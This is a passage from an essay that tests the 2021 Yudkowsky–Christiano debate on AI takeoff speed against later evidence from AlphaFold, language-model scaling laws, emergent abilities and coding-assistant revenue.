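Yudkowsky made his main claim about usefulness on 14 September 2021. He said that the first AlphaFold "presaged" AlphaFold 2, but that only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He also stressed the shock to specialists and DeepMind's unique ability to combine many existing ideas into something so complicated "without a prior example". Later, he cited AlphaFold 2 against Hanson's expectation that somebody else would have a system 90% as good before DeepMind built it.

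Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, but he guessed that its value was "pretty small". In general, he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it worked well. A large jump in accuracy could therefore be consistent with his view if relatively little money depended on it.

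Yudkowsky said that neither version of AlphaFold had made much difference in the real world, and he blamed the same regulatory delays that held up vaccines. The two men agreed in 2021 that the economic effect was small but disagreed about why, so a small effect since then can't, by itself, show which of them was right.

### How surprised people were

AlQuraishi's account supports Yudkowsky's claim about shock. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed its median score was about 80. A few days later he learned that the score was 92.4. He was astonished, and wrote that he had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid. He had thought such accuracy might be impossible without simulating the physics of the molecule.

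CASP's organisers had made the same assumption. In 2008, they added a category for refining predictions because they believed that methods based on patterns in data would eventually reach a limit and need help from physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the 2020 results suggested this was wrong. None of the refined predictions came close to the accuracy AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

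Experts had therefore been wrong about both the timing and the kind of method that would work, and extrapolating earlier scores would not have corrected the second mistake.

Public forecasters seem to have been less surprised. From early 2019, Metaculus users gave more than an 80% chance to a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031. Assuming a constant annual chance, 80% over twelve years implies about 12% a year, or 24% by the end of 2020, which would make a breakthrough by then unexpected but not shocking. AlphaFold 2 also didn't meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough, so forecasters may have had something more impressive in mind.

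The forecasters and the structural biologists were answering different questions. The forecasters had to predict only whether a breakthrough would come within twelve years, without explaining how. AlQuraishi had a detailed picture of the remaining obstacles, and it made him too pessimistic. Yudkowsky is right if he is claiming only that specialists were surprised. But the Metaculus forecasts are some evidence against the stronger claim that anybody who thinks like Christiano must have been surprised, because Metaculus users' forecasts about AI tended to be close to Christiano's views.

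### Whether only DeepMind could have built it

In June 2021, about seven months after the CASP14 results, Baker's group released a preprint describing RoseTTAFold. The group had built the program after hearing DeepMind's presentation at the conference. AlQuraishi complained that the presentation was "heavy on ideas and insinuations" but contained almost no detail. RoseTTAFold processes sequences, pairs of positions and three-dimensional coordinates in parallel, and passes information among them. It was clearly more accurate than every CASP14 entry except AlphaFold 2, which was more accurate still. It could predict a structure in about ten minutes on a single gaming computer.

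*Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper on 15 July 2021, the same day that *Nature* published DeepMind's paper and DeepMind released its code. Baker's group had therefore closed much of the gap with AlphaFold 2 without using DeepMind's paper or code.

RoseTTAFold does not refute what Yudkowsky said about DeepMind, because Baker's group did have a prior example. It knew the problem was solvable and roughly which ideas had worked. AlQuraishi thought this knowledge was decisive. Before CASP14, nobody knew whether the solution would take a year or a century, but afterwards he regarded most of the remaining problems as engineering.

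The evidence also supports Yudkowsky's point against Hanson. Baker's group was the closest competitor in 2020, and its average TM-score in free modelling was 73% of AlphaFold 2's. Even that figure overstates the group's relative performance, because random predictions score well above zero, so its predictions were far from 90% as good as AlphaFold 2's.

But the speed of imitation also matters for takeoff, because it limits how long a leader has to turn its lead into a decisive advantage. Christiano had granted that a leader could pull ahead. DeepMind's lead over a similar system lasted about seven months from the announcement, plus however long it had already kept the method to itself. A self-improving AI might do a great deal in seven months, but AlphaFold 2 could only predict more protein structures.

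### Complexes, CASP16 and AlphaFold 3

Most proteins work with other proteins, and CASP14 brought little progress in predicting how they fit together. AlQuraishi expected this problem to be easier than the one DeepMind had just solved, and he was right. In October 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained on protein complexes. DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but many other groups built its programs into their own. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that the success rate for predicting the overall shape and contact surfaces of complexes rose from 31% in CASP14 to 90% in CASP15.

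This was another large jump between rounds, but it was much easier to foresee than the first, because experts knew what to try next once a method for single chains existed. It also shows that a jump in one metric can lead to a jump in a related one a year or two later.

Progress since then has been more uneven. In CASP15, the best prediction for one large protein came from AlphaFold 2 and had a GDT_TS of only 24. In CASP16, in 2024, the leading groups got the basic shape right for nearly all single-protein units. They gained some accuracy on complexes, often by generating many predictions with AlphaFold and choosing better among them. They still did poorly on RNA molecules with no known relatives and on estimating how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to its target.

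DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts the shapes of proteins together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules, including many drugs. It relies less on aligned sequences than AlphaFold 2. It also replaces AlphaFold 2's rigid objects with a diffusion model, a network that starts with randomly scattered atoms and gradually moves them into place.

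DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 3's code at first. By the end of November 2024, a start-up had released Chai-1 and researchers at MIT had released Boltz-1, similar systems that came close to its accuracy. Other groups had again needed only about half a year to imitate DeepMind's system, this time using a published description of the method.

In October 2024 the Nobel committee gave half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for predicting protein structures, and the other half to Baker for designing new proteins. Four years is an unusually short time between a discovery and a Nobel Prize, which is good evidence that chemists consider the advance important but weak evidence of its economic value.

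### From accuracy to use in the laboratory

Yudkowsky's claim about a threshold of usefulness has a sound technical basis. In X-ray crystallography, the most common way of measuring a protein's structure, the detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but not the phase of the scattered waves, which a crystallographer also needs to reconstruct the protein. One way to estimate the phases is to calculate them from an approximate model of the same protein, but this usually fails unless the model is accurate to within about 2 Å.

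AlphaFold 2's median error over all targets was about 1.6 Å. AlQuraishi had expected the field to reach about 4 Å in 2022, and he thought the runner-up's 2020 results were roughly in line with that. A model with an error of 4 Å is nearly useless for solving crystal structures, so reducing the error to 1.6 Å makes a model much more useful than the numerical improvement suggests. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that predictions from CASP14 had already helped to solve difficult crystal structures. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, said the predictions had allowed his group to solve a structure it had been stuck on for nearly ten years.

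Earlier systems did have some uses, however. AlQuraishi mentions three papers in which researchers had designed new proteins with trRosetta, a program very similar to the first AlphaFold. The threshold applied only to certain uses of protein prediction, as Christiano's view would lead us to expect. If a technology has many possible uses with different requirements, a steady improvement in accuracy will make them feasible one after another. AlphaFold 2 improved so much in one step that many became feasible at once.

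Researchers then adopted AlphaFold 2 quickly. In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put about 350,000 predicted structures online, including those of nearly every human protein. A year later they expanded the database to more than 200 million structures, covering almost all catalogued proteins. By late 2025 DeepMind counted more than three million users. Laboratories did not need to buy equipment or get regulatory approval to use the predictions, so little delayed adoption after the jump in accuracy.

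Some later discoveries would have been hard to make without AlphaFold 2. In 2024 a group led by Andrea Pauli in Vienna used AlphaFold-Multimer to look for proteins involved in fertilisation. The program predicted that a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, joins with two others to form a complex that binds to the egg. Experiments in zebrafish supported the prediction, and the group found evidence of a similar complex in human sperm.

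The evidence on research output as a whole is more modest. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, reported in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures to the public database. It also found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold 2. These comparisons can't fully separate the program's effect from the kind of researcher who adopts it, since productive laboratories may try new tools sooner. DeepMind has publicised the results, which is a reason for some extra caution.

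The 40% figure suggests that Yudkowsky was premature in saying that AlphaFold 2 would start to replace other methods. For some purposes, biologists now use a prediction instead of measuring the structure. But laboratories as a whole did not measure fewer structures after 2021, and they used predictions to solve harder ones. AlQuraishi had foreseen this in 2020, when he wrote that crystallography would benefit at first and begin to lose ground only after three to five years or more.

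### Drug development

AlQuraishi also predicted that AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery in the short term. Knowing the shape of a target protein helps chemists at an early stage, but most of the cost of a new drug comes later, in biological research and in tests on animals and people. If finding structures is 5% of the work, a program that does it instantly and for free reduces the total by only 5%.

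AlQuraishi's explanation, unlike Yudkowsky's, would apply even without regulators, because someone would still need to find out whether a molecule is safe and works in the body. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, many because they harm patients in unexpected ways or don't help them enough. Knowing the accurate structure of one protein rarely lets researchers predict either problem.

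Predicted structures do seem to work well in the early stage of drug discovery. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu, Brian Shoichet and colleagues used computers to search very large libraries of molecules for ones likely to bind to two brain receptors. They ran the search once with AlphaFold 2's predictions and once with measured structures, then tested the most promising molecules in the laboratory. About the same proportion bound each time. This is stronger evidence than that from most earlier tests, which checked only whether a program could recognise known drugs. But a molecule that binds is still many years away from being a medicine.

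DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop drugs using these methods. Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024 and raised $600 million from investors in 2025. It first expected to begin human trials in 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. The investment shows that informed people expect the technology to become valuable, but most of that value depends on trials that have not happened yet.

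By a rough calculation, AlphaFold 2 would have to be worth well over $1.2 billion to surprise Christiano under his test. DeepMind named 30 people on its CASP14 abstract. If each had cost $1 million a year for the four years of the project, the total would have been $120 million, a tenth of that. Drug companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, so a lasting saving of even 0.6% would exceed $1.2 billion within a year. Christiano's guess that the value was small could therefore easily turn out to be wrong.

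DeepMind's accounts don't show AlphaFold 2's economic value, because the company gave the structures away. Yudkowsky had raised this problem in the same conversation when he pointed out, while discussing Codex, that a company's income can be much smaller than the value it creates. The studies published so far count structures, citations and patents, which are better measures of scientific use than of money saved.

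## Transformers, GPT-3 and Codex: smooth error curves and uneven abilities

AlphaFold 2's design drew partly on the transformer, but transformers have mainly been used in language models, where researchers can measure progress much more finely than in Go or protein structure. A laboratory can train one design at many sizes and plot the errors, so it's fairly easy to see whether the curve jumps. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more about whether that was the right curve to watch than about whether it jumped.

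Yudkowsky had cited transformers as a key insight. On 14 September 2021 he also said that somebody looking at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 could say that "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click". Later that night he asked Christiano whether graphs of error against model size would jump when transformers were added. Christiano didn't expect much of a jump, though he had only one such graph in mind. He thought transformers had helped significantly with the tasks of their time, but no more than larger models or other design improvements would have. He added that they had arrived before people began testing models on the tasks where transformers help most.

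Yudkowsky could accept all of this. He replied that a world-ending technology might also begin without a big jump on existing tasks, then improve much faster on tasks that few people were paying attention to yet.

### The power law and the older design

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 0 would mean that it always gave the right token a probability of 100%.

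Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss follows a power law. If the model has enough data and training time, then

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of adjustable settings, or parameters, and N₀ is a constant of about 88 trillion. Doubling the model's size lowers the loss by about 5%, and making it a hundred times larger lowers it by about 30%. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about that large, and GPT-3's loss stayed close to the curve that smaller models had traced. On this measure GPT-3 was no jump at all relative to its size.

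The transformer's arrival is harder to judge. Before 2017, most language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed summary of what it has read. In the September log of Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said that LSTMs with up-to-date refinements lag "like 3x behind transformers", citing figure 7 of Kaplan's paper. If a transformer needed only a third of the parameters for the same loss, an LSTM of equal size would have a loss about 9% higher. A laboratory could get this useful gain by building a larger model instead.

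In Figure 7, however, the gap widens as the models grow, rather than staying at a constant factor. This is because LSTMs predict the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers do, but stop improving after roughly 100 tokens, while transformers improve throughout. Christiano allowed for some of this when he guessed that careful tuning would let the older design "keep up for longer". He also noted that nobody had much reason to tune an LSTM that well, since it would still be worse than a transformer.

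Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later measured the difference more carefully in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the transformer improved performance as much as multiplying training computation by between 3 and 46 would have. They also estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the transformer represents between one and four years of progress in methods.

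In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at several scales and found that their losses fall at different rates as computation increases. If the transformer's loss falls as C^−a and the LSTM's as C^−b, where C is the amount of training computation and a is larger than b, then the LSTM needs more computation to match the transformer's loss, by a factor proportional to C^(a/b − 1). If a were 10% larger than b, a millionfold increase in C would make that factor about four times as large. Most of the other innovations they tested gave about the same benefit at every scale.

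This result favours Yudkowsky. It fits his idea of an innovation that looks modest at first and matters much more later, and a graph from 2017 would have understated its importance. Christiano had said that a design change that helped as much as making the model ten times larger, on a task of likely economic value, would suggest that the world worked more as Yudkowsky thought. The transformer may pass that test at large scale, though Christiano also expected perhaps one innovation of that size in any important task.

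Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction about future designs. Christiano proposed changes, and Yudkowsky called each one large or small. He counted a layer that solves an optimisation problem internally as large, for example, but not the reuse of results from one stretch of text in the next. Christiano soon noticed that, by these standards, large changes were already happening more than once a year. Yudkowsky answered that a large change usually brings only a small improvement. He said he wouldn't have predicted the transformer's success from a description of it, and Christiano doubted that anyone could have. They therefore had to argue about the size of the gains, which again raised the question of what to measure.

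### GPT-3 and the Penn Treebank

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 to "remarkably little interest from researchers", according to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern in *scaling hypothesis*. By the time MIRI published the takeoff log, many people considered GPT-3 one of the most surprising systems in the field. Readers of the log argued over whether GPT-3 had broken any trend.

Matthew Barnett, one of those readers, used a benchmark based on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts. Researchers usually report a model's perplexity on it, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 had scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5. Barnett plotted these results with earlier ones and concluded that GPT-3 was a discontinuity, but "not a very shocking one". Ordinary progress would have reached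 the same perplexity in one or two more years.

Gwern objected that perplexity had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact. An observer can't tell from a particular perplexity whether a model will be able to translate, write code or learn a task from a few examples. He challenged Barnett to find anybody who had said in 2018 at what size these abilities would appear, or to say what a model ten times larger than GPT-3 would do. He thought the case for using Elo in Go was much better, because Go programs are built to win, while almost nobody wants a low perplexity for its own sake.

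Barnett replied that he was claiming only that the measured result had been predictable. He found it "a bit suspicious" that the supposed jumps were always in quantities that were hard to measure. He also cited a Google paper on Meena, a 2020 chatbot, in which people's ratings of the replies for sense and specificity rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. In that case, a smooth curve in perplexity did predict something users care about.

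Another reader, Edouard Harris, answered that some of the jumps, such as the one in arithmetic, were easy to measure. He also argued that accurate forecasts of a model's abilities at a given size would be worth a great deal of money, so if nobody had published any, it was probably because nobody could make them.

Part of this dispute disappears because GPT-3 could follow a smooth trend and still surprise people. Gwern himself wrote that GPT-3 mattered because it showed that trends had continued when most experts expected them to stop. Christiano agreed, and said that the pessimists had relied on weak arguments. People who trusted the trend would have been less surprised by GPT-3 than people who did not, which supports Christiano's method. But they could have predicted from the trend only that the next model would be better, not which tasks it would be better at.

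### How a smooth curve produces a sudden score

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, a grader gives credit only if every token is right, and the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then q¹⁰. In each row of the table, the model makes half as many token errors as in the row above.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer correct | Thirty-token answer correct |
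|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.975 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score on ten-token answers from 0.11 to 0.60. On thirty-token answers, it raises the score from almost zero to a fifth. Scores on tests with answers of different lengths therefore seem to jump at different times, even though the model is improving steadily. The table is only a rough guide because it assumes that errors are independent, and in practice one mistake often causes others.

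GPT-3's arithmetic is a good example of abilities improving unevenly with scale. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight similarly designed models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave them sums to complete after a few worked examples. On two-digit addition, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was right about 12% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model about 56%, and the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 every time. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model was right less than 10% of the time and GPT-3 80%. GPT-3's accuracy fell to 26% with four digits and 9% with five.

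OpenAI had not trained any of the models specifically on arithmetic. The smaller models' three-digit scores alone gave little reason to expect 80% from the next one. But OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so some of the abruptness comes from the size of that step. Harris likewise wrote that an ability can follow a continuous curve and still be halfway up it after a single increase in scale.

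### Whether emergent abilities are real

One reader of the log had predicted at least two examples in 2022, and at least 100 by 2030, of abilities that improve disproportionately when a model becomes a hundred times larger. Researchers reported examples much faster than that. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of cases in which several families of models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. That November, Wei published a list of 137 emergent abilities.

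Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from researchers at many institutions. Before the final results appeared, a reader of the takeoff log reported that the average score began to rise faster once models passed about 10 billion parameters. Another reader suggested that this might reflect how people had chosen the tests. Contributors wanted tasks that existing models couldn't do, so many tests would start near zero and rise together later. The final BIG-bench paper reported that sudden improvement was most common on tasks with several steps and on those with "brittle" scoring, as the table above would lead us to expect.

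In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-bench depended on two ways of scoring. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. When they scored GPT models' arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden rise became a steady one. With enough questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did a little better than chance. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced apparent emergence in simple image-recognition networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

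This result weakens the claim that something abrupt happens inside the models. It does less damage to Yudkowsky's position, because all-or-nothing scoring is often the kind that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. As with the nuclear pile, progress towards a threshold can be measurable but useless. Christiano would reply that a forecaster who measures partial success can anticipate full success. He described roughly this approach in September 2021, when he said that performance on hard problems may stay flat for a while and then rise, so forecasters should test models on problems of varying difficulty.

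OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a good example of such a forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company accurately predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The prediction used the average logarithm of the success rate, which removes much of the curvature in the table above. The report also says that some abilities remained hard to predict.

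In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had reached the same loss and found that they performed about equally well on other tasks. On some of those tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and only then began to improve, even under scoring methods that give partial credit.

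In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues suggest why some jumps remain. They trained the same small networks many times, changing only the random starting point. On some tasks, such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data, each network either learned a general method or failed to, with few in between. As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose smoothly. A laboratory that trains only one model at each size would see a sudden breakthrough, which might come earlier or later by luck.

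Forecasts of particular abilities often fail, even with good methods. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple predictable trend only 39% of the time. Small choices, such as the text used to measure the loss, could change the apparent trend.

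Christiano was therefore right about the loss, and many of the abilities that seemed to appear suddenly had been improving before anyone noticed. Gwern was right that people can't predict from the loss alone when a given ability will become usable. But this unpredictability is weaker evidence for the discontinuity position than it may seem. To support that position, Yudkowsky needed an example of an ability whose earlier versions had little effect and whose next version had a decisive one, and three-digit addition had nothing close to a decisive effect.

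### Codex as a product

Codex offered a better test because people might pay for it. On 14 September, Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence one day at a surprisingly high base level of tech". He expected various jumps in its ability over the following years, and some imitators from outside. Christiano called the first demonstration "weak enough to be almost useless" and asked why Yudkowsky thought the level was high. Yudkowsky said the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano agreed, but said Codex still wasn't useful either. Neither had much evidence, and Yudkowsky hadn't tried Codex, though he had seen people on the forum Hacker News call it useful.

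Christiano granted that Codex was "unquestionably a radically better tech demo" than earlier ones. He thought the size of a discontinuity depends on when somebody builds the first version. If they build it before it would be very important, its importance grows as people improve it. He expected usefulness to rise smoothly, apart from jumps that depend on when a company releases something.

Two months before this exchange, Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI had published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote 164 short programming problems and counted a solution as correct only if it passed a set of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt. Tabnine, a leading code-completion product, solved 2.6%, and GPT-3 solved almost none. Codex was a large jump over the assistants people could already use, which was the comparison Yudkowsky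 had specified.

Progress inside OpenAI was gradual. Its researchers trained Codex in eight sizes, from 12 million parameters to 12 billion. The smallest did about as well as Tabnine, and a version with 300 million parameters solved 13% of the problems. Each tenfold increase in size added about nine percentage points.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had released general language models in March and June 2021 that solved 6% and 12% of the same problems. Outsiders could therefore see progress in coding before Codex, although EleutherAI's models were not finished coding assistants.

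Christiano's phrase "almost useless" was probably too harsh, at least for simple work. In 2022, Microsoft's GitHub, which had built its Copilot assistant on Codex, asked 95 programmers to write a small web server. Those with Copilot finished about 56% faster. GitHub stood to benefit from a favorable result. The task was also short and self-contained, so the experiment is weak evidence about work on large existing programs.

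### What people paid for coding assistants

Christiano guessed that Codex's value might quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced sharply in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He proposed that Christiano should win if income rose as a smooth exponential and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier", but they never agreed on how to measure this.

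GitHub began charging $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022 and had 400,000 subscribers a month later. That would be $48 million a year if all of them had paid, but many were on free trials. Microsoft reported more than a million paying users in October 2023. In July 2024 it said Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018, when GitHub was reportedly earning at least $200 million a year.

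Two newer products then grew much faster. Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, reached annualized revenue of $100 million in January 2025, $500 million in June and $1 billion in November, and Bloomberg reported $2 billion in early 2026. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in May 2025. The company said the product's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in November and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. These assistants can edit many files, run the program and correct their own mistakes, while the first Copilot mainly suggested the next few lines of code.

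The table compares these figures with Christiano's guess, starting at its upper limit of $10 million in 2021. The early amounts are estimates based on subscriber numbers.

| Date | Products counted | Annual rate | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Copilot | up to $48 million | $20 million |
| October 2023 | Copilot | about $120 million | $40 million |
| July 2024 | Copilot | at least $200 million | $80 million |
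| November 2025 | Cursor and Claude Code | about $2 billion | $160 million |
| February 2026 | Cursor and Claude Code | about $4.5 billion | $320 million |

For the first two years, revenue was two or three times Christiano's guess but grew at about the rate he had suggested. By early 2026 it was about 14 times his guess, even without counting Copilot. Between July 2024 and February 2026, it doubled every four or five months.

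Revenue from coding assistants rose by a factor of about 22 in the 1.6 years after July 2024, or about 4.5 doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling a year, that would have taken 4.5 years. Revenue was therefore about three years ahead of its earlier trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. That trend also covers only two years of sales, which is a short period to extrapolate from.

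Christiano was right that the first product would earn little and that revenue would pass through every level on the way up. But he badly underestimated the speed, which was the kind of error Yudkowsky had warned about. Yudkowsky also chose well in naming coding as a field with so little regulation that revenue might leap. Claude Code comes closest to such a leap, going from no public sales to $1 billion a year in six months. But Cursor was already earning hundreds of millions from a similar product, partly by using Anthropic's models, so investors and customers had anticipated the market.

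Yudkowsky had warned that revenue can understate a product's value, but it can also overstate it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Microsoft was losing an average of more than $20 a month on each Copilot user, so early sales partly reflected a subsidy.

Customers may also overestimate how much AI tools help them. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, mostly Cursor, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and its tools are now out of date. Still, Cursor's revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million a year in roughly the same months, so sales in that period can't have closely tracked measured time savings.

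## Whether investment explains the jumps

Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, but he didn't expect a similar jump on the way to general AI. In the September conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said DeepMind could make so much progress because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". His explanation runs roughly as follows:

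1. Large jumps happen mostly where few people have been working, because the easy improvements are still there to be made.
2. Go was such a field until DeepMind took it over from lone programmers with a large, well-funded team.
3. When a goal is worth a lot of money, many people work towards it.
4. AI that can transform the world is worth an enormous amount and takes a great deal of work to build, so the path to it will be crowded long before anybody reaches the end.
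5. Jumps like the one in Go will therefore be rare on that path.

He was more confident in some of these claims than in others. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a discussion over several days with Ngo, Yudkowsky and others, he called it a strong empirical fact that useful technology takes a lot of work, and a slightly weaker fact about society that bigger returns attract more people. He also described the argument as a contrast between innovation and industry, in which inventions start small and matter little, then become industries as people improve and invest in them. He thought deep learning was already such an industry in 2021, because its new ideas increasingly brought gains that a laboratory could also get from a modestly larger model.

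### Effort and jumps in past cases

Christiano's description of Go is accurate. One person, Rémi Coulom, wrote Crazy Stone, while DeepMind's 2016 paper has 20 authors, who could also use Google's computers. Carl Shulman made money betting on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), he said that a big part of his reason was that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software. He had also extrapolated from the version that beat Fan Hui and considered how DeepMind decides when to risk a match. Shulman gave this account five years later, but it suggests that the investment explanation is more than an excuse made in hindsight, because someone who followed the spending had a reason to expect Go programs to break their trend.

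The investment explanation combines the claim that neglected fields contain easy improvements with the claim that a trend set by lone programmers is a poor guide to what a team with a hundred times their resources will do. The first claim stops applying once a field becomes crowded. The sudden increases in effort behind the second also become harder as budgets grow, because nobody can multiply spending by a hundred once it is a noticeable share of the world economy. They could still occur if AI took over AI research, since a company might then add the equivalent of thousands of researchers within months. Christiano conceded something close to this when he said that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go, it would happen extremely fast.

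Earlier Go programs lacked the right method as well as money. Facebook's tiny team and later KataGo made large gains on small budgets because they had that method. DeepMind's budget probably determined how soon somebody put the whole method together, but a large budget spent on the old methods would have achieved much less.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Programmers had worked on chess for decades, and neural networks put chess engines only a year or two ahead of trend, as the explanation predicts. Protein structure prediction fits less well, because AlphaFold 2 was a large jump even though many groups had competed in CASP for decades. Christiano could answer that a hundred academic groups with small budgets don't make a crowded field by the drug industry's standards.

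Nuclear weapons are harder to explain this way, because few fields have ever been as crowded as weapons research during the Second World War. Christiano first said it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country outspending practically everybody else on weapons, but he corrected himself because the Manhattan Project had taken only a couple of per cent of America's munitions budget. Shulman noted that other powers could have bet more on the bomb but didn't, partly because the United States could afford many bets at once. He added that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. Spending seems to be a better predictor of who will make a jump than of whether one will happen.

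### Whether money finds the right place

Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but argued in the discussion with Ngo and others that this fits both his view and Christiano's. He said Christiano also has to assume that the work costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion will already buy large benefits because there are no big thresholds in between. Yudkowsky thought that some projects need 20 or even 200 people, but that a core group of researchers often gains little from growing beyond about 50.

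He also argued that a field can attract heavy investment while one area within it gets almost none. Many firms were investing in "Better Software" when a small team with Google's chips pulled ahead in Go. Christiano replied that investment in software generally gives no reason to expect slow progress in Go, because hardly anybody was investing in Go. For the analogy to carry over, he said, Yudkowsky must claim that people won't be working on how to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, not just that they will be looking in slightly the wrong place while somebody has a cleverer idea.

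Yudkowsky doubted that investors are so alert. On 20 September 2021, shares were falling sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, which he had read about several weeks earlier. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research and are much easier to enter, so he asked why wise investment should make the effects of AI early and smooth if even those markets react late. Christiano answered that the market had fallen 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks, so more than half of the fall came before the news Yudkowsky had cited. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings in shares closer to Evergrande.

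The software industry was a better example for him. He said its history from 1980 to 2000 refuted every way he could find to apply Christiano's model, because small teams so often beat large corporations. One reader of the logs pointed out that a fair test has to include the start-ups that failed. Investors would clearly be overlooking something if start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while other investments earned 5%, but if start-ups earned 10%, the difference might only be a reward for risk.

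Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about machine translation. Yudkowsky guessed that about 300 programmers worldwide were working on it, most of them applying known techniques to another language or making tiny changes for a publication. He thought GPT-3's understanding of text suggested that very good translation was within reach, and that people could fail to notice this for a long time. Christiano asked why the builders of transformative AI wouldn't miss such opportunities too, leaving Google to get there by slow and boring steps. He also asked what difference between the two fields would justify giving a surprise upset a 50% probability in transformative AI but less than 10% in translation, if those were Yudkowsky's estimates.

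Readers raised the example of DeepL, a small German company that one of them said had beaten Google at translation with far less computing power and data. When asked for independent evidence, that reader found conflicting studies and concluded only that the two were in the same league. Readers then tried to estimate Google's investment. One thought its translation service cost around $1 billion a year to run, and another thought this figure was at least ten thousand times too high. If outsiders can't tell how crowded the field is for such a familiar product, they will struggle to use crowding to make forecasts.

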